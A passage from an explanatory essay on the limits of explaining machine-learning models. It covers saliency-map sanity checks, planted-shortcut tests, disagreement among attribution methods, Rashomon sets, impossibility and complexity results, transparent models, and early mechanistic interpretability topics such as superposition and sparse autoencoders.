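| Gradients of the smooth versions | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The halves are a fair way to divide responsibility for the refusal, and the ones and zeros show whether changing one thing would help the applicant. But someone who doesn't know what the scores measure could easily give her the wrong advice.

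### Scrambling what the network has learned

The correct scores are easy to find for a rule with two inputs, but nobody knows them for an image network with millions of parameters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't need them. If a heat map shows what a network has learned, erasing what the network has learned should change the map.

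"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the layers nearest the output. At each stage, it compared new heat maps with the originals. It repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially, as did the maps from GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

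Integrated gradients fell in between. After several stages of scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in the map. But the scrambling had reshuffled positive and negative scores, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost at once. Integrated gradients multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image stays visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

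In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until their outputs matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. These networks had only memorised the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, even though the networks had not learned to recognise digits.

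The researchers compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly like this output. An edge detector can draw the same outline of a bird that, in a heat map, seems to show a network attending to the bird. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the heat map is plausible without being faithful.

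*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated these tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified did respond to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Perhaps guided backpropagation had failed the original test partly because a picture with one object gives trained and random networks similar outlines to highlight. Sarpong and Commey similarly treat the test as a check on one implementation and one data set, which can't establish how good a formula is.

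Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled the weights of a new image classifier layer by layer, found that its maps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test rules out one serious fault but doesn't show that the scores are right. A program that used the network's weights as the seed for a random pattern of dots would also pass, since new weights would give new dots.

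### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test whether a map is right by training a network to rely on a feature they have chosen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. They also tried stripes or a blurred background in place of the tag, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

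They first confirmed that the networks had learned to rely on the tag. They added it to images that a network had placed in another class and counted how many the network then moved to the pre-puberty class. If more than 85% moved, they treated the network as relying on the tag. In the normal networks they used for comparison, the share was below 10% for every class and every planted signal.

For a network that relies on the tag, the correct map of a tagged image highlights only the tag. The researchers measured how closely each real map resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. On the bone-age task, plain gradients scored 0.65 and integrated gradients 0.67. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, scored highest at 0.81. An engineer who already suspected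 that the network relied on the tag could therefore use a heat map to support her suspicion.

The same maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers gave tagged images to a normal network, which ignored the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal map of a network that relied on it. The similarity scores were 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. A bright patch on the tag in Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures would therefore not have been enough to show that their network relied on it, so they needed to edit the pictures.

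An engineer who has never heard of the tag is worse off, because she may look only at images without one. To imitate her situation, the researchers took untagged images and compared the maps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a normal network. The guided backpropagation maps were very similar (0.75 for bone age), so they would not have warned her. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods would not have warned her either, but the evidence is less clear because the maps did differ noticeably. However, two networks can differ for many reasons, and in practice an engineer has no normal version of her network to compare it with. When the planted signal was a blurred background, every method performed poorly, even when the user knew what to look for.

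*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different scoring method in response, designed to compare all types of explanation on signals that the user doesn't know about, and argued that some methods may detect these signals after all. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistician could use a measurable difference between two sets of maps, but a person looking at one set might not notice anything.

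Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some were warned to watch for planted signals. Among unwarned participants, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among warned participants, only TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names in advance, brought the median down to 2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, left it at 3.

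### Methods that disagree

A data scientist usually has no planted answer to check against, so a natural precaution is to run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who worked with such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods gave different inputs the highest scores, ranked the inputs differently, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the output, but not when only the sizes of the scores differed, since the methods use different scales. One described a loan refusal where one method scored bankruptcy as counting towards the refusal and another scored it as counting against.

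Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their models was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether a commercial program would rate the defendant as likely to reoffend. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

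For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what they scored. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

On the defendant data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Methods from the two groups can give different but correct scores even for a formula as simple as the lender's, 2 × debt − 3 × income, which explains some of the disagreement. For an applicant with no debts, the gradient for debt is still 2, because borrowing would raise her risk. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives debt a score of 0, because she has no debt to contribute to her risk.

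The researchers also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. The participants chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. In a third of cases they cited the theory behind a method or its publication date. In another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is understandable but risky, because the true explanation of a model that has learned a shortcut will usually look wrong.

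Krishna and colleagues report that, of 14 people who described how they handle conflicting explanations in their everyday work, 12 (86%) had either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving the conflict. Seven of the 12 had personal rules, and five didn't know what to do. The other two people proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a program that makes conflicts visible by showing LIME, two versions of Shapley values and a set of extracted if-then rules side by side for the same model. On credit and weather data, the program revealed discrepancies between the rules and the scores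 that a user of a single method would have missed. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one with no background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the scores.

Even a single method can give different scores for the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with detecting floods in radar images, describes how scores shift when the user changes the baseline or the way parts of the image are covered. The same can happen with the "and" lender. If we compare the refused applicant with someone who has large debts and a good income, instead of someone with neither problem, her low income gets a Shapley value of 1 and her debts get 0, because both people have large debts.

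### An answer key for 2026

The most recent known-answer test appears in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026). The paper first distinguishes two possible answer keys. One lists the variables that determine the label in the data, and the other lists the inputs that affect the model's output. For the horse classifier, the first key would list the animal and the second would list the tag. The paper uses the second kind, because a good explanation of a bad model should highlight the tag.

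The researchers measure a part's true importance by removing it from the input and recording how much the network's output drops. Their images come from an earlier collection of computer-drawn birds, whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. Removing a part from a real photograph leaves a hole that may change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the part. The computer-drawn birds avoid this problem because the training set already includes birds with missing parts. One test used silhouettes of the birds. Another used each outline traced as a series of distances from the centre, which resembles a sensor reading over time. A third used tables of three numbers.

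They measured how much each method's scores overlapped with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. On the silhouettes, integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, DeepLIFT, did best with only 0.38, while LIME came last with 0.29. On a second measure, of how well each method separated relevant regions from irrelevant ones, LIME came first with 0.93 and integrated gradients scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. LIME had divided the image into patches that followed the outline of the bird, so it seldom scored the background highly, but it was poor at picking out the right part of the bird. The best method therefore depends on how one measures closeness to the true scores, even when those scores are known.

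On the series, the highest score was 0.52, for RISE, a method that covers random stretches of the input and averages the effects. KernelSHAP scored 0.007. The researchers suspect it did badly because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate input, and because they gave it only a small set of reference cases to save computing time.

On tabular data, plain gradients scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The test favoured gradients because the researchers defined an input's true importance as the change in output when that input falls by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost the definition of a gradient. KernelSHAP measured something different, since it compared each case with a baseline of zero. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of its low score, because three inputs have only eight subsets.

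The bird test also favours methods that measure the effect of removing one part at a time. Suppose a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail. Removing just one changes nothing, so the answer key gives both an importance of zero, as in the "or" example. A method that gave each part half the credit would score lower.

### Different methods for different questions

Defenders of input attribution can cite much of this evidence. Plain gradients passed the scrambling tests. Several methods found a visible tag when the user knew to look for it, which is useful because engineers often have a suspicion to check. Many of the apparent failures came from using a method for a question it isn't suited to answer. Mathematicians have also proved that no attribution method can satisfy all of a certain short list of reasonable requirements, so it makes little sense to wait for one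 that suits every purpose.

Sarpong and Commey make this defence a general principle. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods use the same baseline, treat absent inputs the same way and alter the case in the same way. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the user's choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report alongside any set of scores.

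The checklist is sensible, but the principle goes a little too far. If a model adds up separate effects, as the lender's formula does, Shapley values and the removal of single inputs give identical scores for any fixed baseline. When the scores differ, the effect of at least one input must depend on another. Removal gives higher scores in the "and" example, because both inputs are needed, and lower scores in the "or" example, because either input is enough. A user who calculated both sets of scores would therefore learn something about the model that neither set shows alone. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to interactions and correlations among inputs, and divides the data into regions where these matter less and the methods agree more.

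The defence also works only for users who can state their question precisely and know which method answers it. The people in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose by reputation, habit or intuition, even though most of them had used such methods in their own work.

### From artificial models to real ones

Known-answer tests show how a method performs on models that researchers built to have a known answer, but people want explanations of models whose answers nobody knows. Better test design can reduce this limitation but not remove it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture the complexity of real cases, and present their framework as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that their planted-signal results, which all come from image networks, may not extend to other kinds of data.

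Methods probably perform differently on artificial cases than on the models people use. In the bone-age experiments, a single planted signal marked one class, and the researchers kept only networks that depended on it heavily. The horse classifier's tag appeared on only some of the pictures, and the classifier relied on other clues as well. A method that finds one strong clue might do worse when a model combines several weak ones. Researchers can make their artificial cases more realistic, and in a benchmark called Pando they have planted rules in language models, but even with each improvement, the models they build still differ from the ones people use.

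Nobody can check directly whether a method that succeeds on artificial models also succeeds on real ones, because that would require knowing the correct explanation of a real model. Failures on artificial models are more useful. If a method highlights a tag that a network is known to ignore, a radiologist has good reason not to rely on the method's highlights alone, even though the experiment was artificial.

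## Mathematical limits on explanation

Researchers may be able to fix a method that highlights a tag the network ignores, but other obstacles would remain however good the methods became. Mathematicians have proved theorems about several of them. One obstacle arises before anyone tries to explain a model, because many different models usually fit the same training data about equally well.

### Many models for the same data

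Different models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He gave the example of finding the best linear model that uses five of 30 input variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting models usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. One of them might make blood pressure look important while another leaves it out.

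Researchers now call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. Let F be a class of models, such as all linear models with certain inputs, let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The user chooses ε. The test score's margin of error is a natural value, since the test can't reliably distinguish models whose scores differ by less than that. By this standard, the eight pneumonia models of the 1990s were practically tied.

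Suppose a lender buys each applicant's total debt, in thousands of dollars, from two credit agencies, and the two figures x₁ and x₂ are identical for everyone in its records. The lender considers models of the form

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

For an applicant with debts of 8 at both agencies, the output is 8 whatever the value of w, but the explanation changes with w. If w is 1, only the first agency's figure matters, and if w is 0, only the second's does. If w is 2, the second figure has a weight of −1, so larger debts at the second agency appear to lower the risk. More records in which the two figures match would not help the lender choose between these explanations.

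The choice of w matters once the first agency starts counting student loans and the second does not. An applicant whose figures are now 10 and 4 gets a score of 10 if w is 1, 7 if w is ½, 4 if w is 0, and 16 if w is 2.

Near-duplicate measurements cause almost the same problem as exact duplicates, which seldom occur in real data. Suppose the true outcome is x₁ plus random noise, the lender measures error as the average squared mistake, and the average squared gap between the agencies' figures is 0.01. The error then exceeds the lowest possible value by (1 − w)² × 0.01. With ε set at 0.01, every w from 0 to 2 gives a model in the Rashomon set.

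According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose the lender trains a model on its two figures twice, getting w = 0.9 the first time and w = 0.1 the second. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it is unstable. A stable ranking keeps the same order for both, so it misdescribes one of them. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. The paper presents the core proof as a four-line contradiction and claims that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they want from a ranking.

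### Training the same network twice

Measuring how much the models in a Rashomon set differ in practice requires experiments. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equivalent scores on held-out data. They looked for underspecification in networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

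They trained the same kind of network on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting values of the parameters. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test might compare groups of patients, use pictures from a different source, or change one example in a way that should not affect the answer. In every field, networks with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

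These differences distinguish underspecification from the problem with the asthma rule. That rule improved a model's score on the available records, so any well-trained model would probably have learned it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. If misleading data were the only problem, identically trained networks would have the same defects. When a problem is underspecified, the data contain too little information to select a sound model over one that uses a shortcut, so the result depends on chance differences in training.

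The horse classifiers may be an example, since both scored well and only one relied on the source tag, but they also differed in design. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments are a clearer test because they held the design constant. The experiments probably understate how much models with similar scores can differ, since changing the random seed yields only the models that one training procedure tends to find.

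An engineer's explanation of the particular network she plans to use can be perfectly faithful even if a second training run would have produced a network that works differently. But then the explanation describes only the result of one run. A biologist who hopes to learn about a disease from the network needs to know which patterns appear in every model whose performance is close to the best, and an explanation of a single network can't show this.

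### One model, many sets of scores

Even with a single model, input attribution can fail to settle what the user wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties, which both Shapley values and integrated gradients have. A method Φ is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the case x and the average output over the baseline:

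Σ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method gives each input the score it would get if its effect were the whole model.

Even in a model with one input, the input's score may not show whether increasing it would raise or lower the output. Suppose two lenders each calculate the probability of approval from income alone, with zero income as the baseline. The first lender's probability rises steadily from 0.2 at zero to 0.6 at $30,000 and keeps rising. The second lender's rises from 0.2 at zero to a peak of 0.8 at $20,000, then falls to 0.6 at $30,000 and keeps falling. For an applicant who earns $30,000, completeness forces the score for income to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models. If she earns another $3,000, however, her probability rises to 0.64 with the first lender and falls to 0.54 with the second. Adding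 separate effects of other inputs to the models would not solve the problem, because linearity keeps the score for income at 0.4.

The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one input changes by up to δ, for instance whether the output rises or falls. She sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule h, which gives the probability that she answers "falls". Let F₀ be all the models that behave in the first way and F₁ all those that behave in the second. The rule's specificity and sensitivity are its worst rates of correct answers on the two groups:

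Spec(h) = inf over f in F₀ of [1 − h(Φ(f))]

Sens(h) = inf over f in F₁ of h(Φ(f))

Here "inf" means, roughly, the smallest value. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

Spec(h) ≤ 1 − Sens(h)

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of ½ each, while always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem implies that no way of reading the scores guarantees better results than guessing. A rule that correctly identifies 90% of falling models in the worst case can therefore guarantee correct answers for at most 10% of rising ones.

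The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline also covers values more than δ away. Second, the class of models includes any model that follows the chosen behaviour near the case and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them the scores do identify the behaviour.

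The proof works because a model can be changed far from the case without changing how it behaves near it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both. They can therefore build two models with the same score, one rising near the case and the other falling, as with the two lenders.

Bilodeau and colleagues made two attempts to answer the objection that training may rarely produce such awkward models. First, they proved that for certain baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time in a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per data set, they varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. Shapley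 values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because the questions concerned small changes around a case. No method did well on the images, but the researchers treated every pixel as a separate input, so this result has little bearing on whether a heat map can locate something as large as a hospital tag.

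*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual requirements on attribution methods, completeness among them, tend to produce similar attributions. Swapping one such method for another may therefore not help much. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. To learn whether an output responds to an input at all, a user can try n random values nearby. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is

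1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. The approach never raises a false alarm, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark, with the same limits, would take about 20,000 runs to pass 90%. At that rate of growth, twenty pixels would take about 200 million.

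### One network, several circuits

Looking inside the network avoids the choice of a baseline, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Researchers who do this often look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A full explanation of a circuit has to specify both where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it follows, and either question can have several right answers.

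Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income (A = 1) or large debts (B = 1), and a network with three neurons makes the decisions. N₁ outputs A, N₂ outputs B, and N₃ outputs A + B. The network refuses the applicant if the three outputs add up to at least 1. If a researcher switches off N₃, N₁ and N₂ still make every decision correctly. N₃ also makes every decision correctly by itself if she switches off the other two. Two circuits with no neuron in common therefore each reproduce the network's behaviour completely.

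The algorithm can also be interpreted in more than one way, even if the researcher keeps only N₃. She could describe the neuron as counting the applicant's problems, since its value is 0, 1 or 2, or as flagging at least one problem whenever its value is above zero. If she tests these descriptions with an intervention that gives N₃ the value it had for another applicant, both predict the same decision, because the network treats 1 and 2 alike.

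Lee and colleagues report this kind of ambiguity in research on large models. Several distinct features can appear to influence the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to identify which one causes it.

Having more than one correct circuit is not always a problem. The tiny network contains two routes to a refusal, and an accurate account would mention both. An engineer who only wants a compact description of the network's decisions can use either circuit, but to stop it from refusing people, the engineer has to find both, because disabling N₃ alone would leave every refusal in place.

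### How long it takes to find an explanation

A researcher can find both circuits in a three-neuron network by trying every combination of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits, so any practical method must be faster than trying them all. Complexity theory, which studies how computing time grows with the size of a problem, can show when such a method is unlikely to exist.

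*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies this theory to questions about a single decision by a model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One question is how few inputs need to change to reverse the decision. Another is which inputs form a sufficient reason, a set whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. A low income is a sufficient reason for refusal by the "or" lender, but not by a lender who refuses only people with both problems. A third question is how many of the possible applicants with certain fixed inputs the model would accept.

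| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Exact number of accepted cases | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

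A problem is "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Most computer scientists believe there isn't one, though nobody has proved it. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even if a computer could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

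Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is easy with a linear model because the inputs don't interact. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a low income, 2 for large debts and 1 for a recent move, and refuses anyone with at least 3 points. If an applicant has all three problems, a computer can find the smallest reason for the refusal by adding the points from largest to smallest until they reach 3. Low income alone gives 3 points, so it is sufficient.

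Neural networks are harder to explain because they can represent any logical formula. A neuron that calculates ReLU(1 − x) outputs "not x", and one calculating ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs "x₁ and x₂". Barceló and colleagues combined such neurons to turn hard logic problems into questions about a network, so a fast method for answering all such questions would also solve those problems quickly. Under a further unproven assumption, they showed that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is harder in some deep networks than in shallower ones, for example with 36 layers compared with 6.

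These results broadly support the common view that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, but the table doesn't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. By this standard, a linear model with thousands of inputs is still easy to interpret, even though no person could follow its calculation.

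*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to find circuits in a neural network. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are switched off. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for all of them. The problem remains hard when the network has few layers, and when the circuit may be a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard.

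A computer can do some less ambitious tasks quickly, such as listing the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. It can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. One way is to start with the whole network and delete neurons until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion is sufficient, and the last neuron deleted is indispensable to it. The circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

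Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works much like this, removing parts one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. They suggest that this explains why such methods often find something useful but miss the smallest circuit, and why a circuit that looks faithful on test examples can fail on other inputs. The circuit found also depends on the order of deletion. In the tiny network, a researcher who starts by deleting N₁ and N₂ will report N₃ as the circuit, while one who starts by deleting N₃ will report N₁ and N₂.

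Estimating accuracy avoids these difficulties because accuracy is an average, and a random sample gives a good estimate of an average however many inputs are possible. A claim about every input, or about the smallest of all possible circuits, can be false because of a single case that the sample missed. For example, it is hard to count exactly how many possible applicants a network accepts, but a user can run the network on 10,000 random applicants and estimate the share it accepts to within about one percentage point. Sampling is inadequate when the share is tiny and the user needs to know whether it is zero.

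### What the hardness results leave open

If a problem is proven hard, then under the standard assumptions no method solves every instance quickly, but a method may still be fast on the networks people actually train. Programmers routinely solve large NP-complete logic problems with specialised software, and Adolfi and colleagues note that questions about a circuit for a single input could be translated into that form. This translation doesn't work for questions about all inputs. Trained networks might also have a regular structure that makes circuits easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

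The proofs concern plain layered networks. Language models contain such networks as components, so the results apply to attempts to find circuits neuron by neuron in those models. The proofs do not show whether the search would be easier with larger units, or with a description that is right only most of the time.

More recent work tries to find where these limits lie. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies when a computer can efficiently explain models that combine the outputs of many smaller ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks to discover circuits automatically, with provable guarantees. Such guarantees would be valuable even for modest claims about a circuit, since a modest claim that is proven is safer to rely on than an ambitious one that nobody can check.

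### Choosing a transparent model instead

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that when the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate, contains many different models, at least one is often simple enough for people to understand. She recommended finding and using that model for high-stakes decisions, which would remove the need for a post-hoc explanation. She also argued that any explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong in some cases.

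Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and its questionnaire has more than 130 items. On records from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

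A 22-year-old defendant with two previous offences can see why the rules count against him, and that they would not if he were 24. He can check whether the court has his age and record right. His lawyer can object to a rule that predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

The pneumonia project also supports Rudin, because its readable model was about as accurate as the neural network. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring sensible behaviour need not reduce accuracy on held-out data. In these cases, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and transparency was small or absent.

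However, a large Rashomon set does not have to contain a transparent model. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, gives a network with different parameters that calculates exactly the same function. A layer of 100 neurons therefore allows an enormous number of equally accurate networks, none easier to understand than the others. Rudin's claim that large Rashomon sets often contain a transparent model is empirical, and researchers have to check it for each kind of problem.

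The best evidence for Rudin's claim comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of offences. Reoffending is also hard for any known model to predict, so using a simple model sacrifices little accuracy. Photographs and text are harder cases because they have no such variables. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several attempts to build more complex models that are interpretable by design, including the Backpack language models. But nobody has shown that a transparent model can match a leading large language model, so Rudin's claim remains untested for the largest networks.

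Even where a transparent model exists, it is seldom the only one. Another list of rules might be just as accurate in Broward County but rate some defendants differently. A defendant can see from the rules exactly why he received his rating, but not why the court chose them over equally accurate rules that would have rated him low-risk. The court would have to justify that choice on grounds other than accuracy.

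## Experiments inside neural networks

Researchers who want to know how a leading language model works have no transparent substitute for it, so they have to study the network itself, which they call mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network's internal activity by intervening in it. A researcher who thinks that certain neurons represent the state of Texas can change their values partway through a calculation and see whether the answer changes as she predicted. Researchers tested the horse classifier in a similar way when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, but they changed the input. Changing the network's internal activity also lets a researcher test claims about the steps between input and output.

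### Neurons that respond to several things

The neuron is the obvious part to start with. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Some of its neurons detected recognisable features, such as curves, but one responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons also appeared to be common in language models. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity as widespread and as a fundamental challenge to interpreting language models neuron by neuron.

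The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having them share neurons. For example, there are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Suppose cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars 1 and 3, poems 1 and 4, boats 2 and 3, trees 2 and 4, and dice 3 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to cats, cars and poems, which are unrelated. The next layer can still distinguish them because each also activates a different second neuron.

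The arrangement fails when features occur together. A cat next to some dice activates all four neurons, and so does a car next to a tree. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for the many things a text might mention. If networks work this way, it is largely arbitrary which features share a neuron, and studying neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand a network.

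Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. One neuron could respond to the sum of two features and another to their difference, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless write that ample evidence shows that networks use superposition. Some of the evidence has turned out to be weaker than it looked. One small artificial network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

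### Sparse autoencoders

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the text. The autoencoder calculates a strength aᵢ for each dictionary entry and then tries to rebuild the list:

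aᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activity that belongs to entry i, and wᵢ, bᵢ and c are further parameters. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

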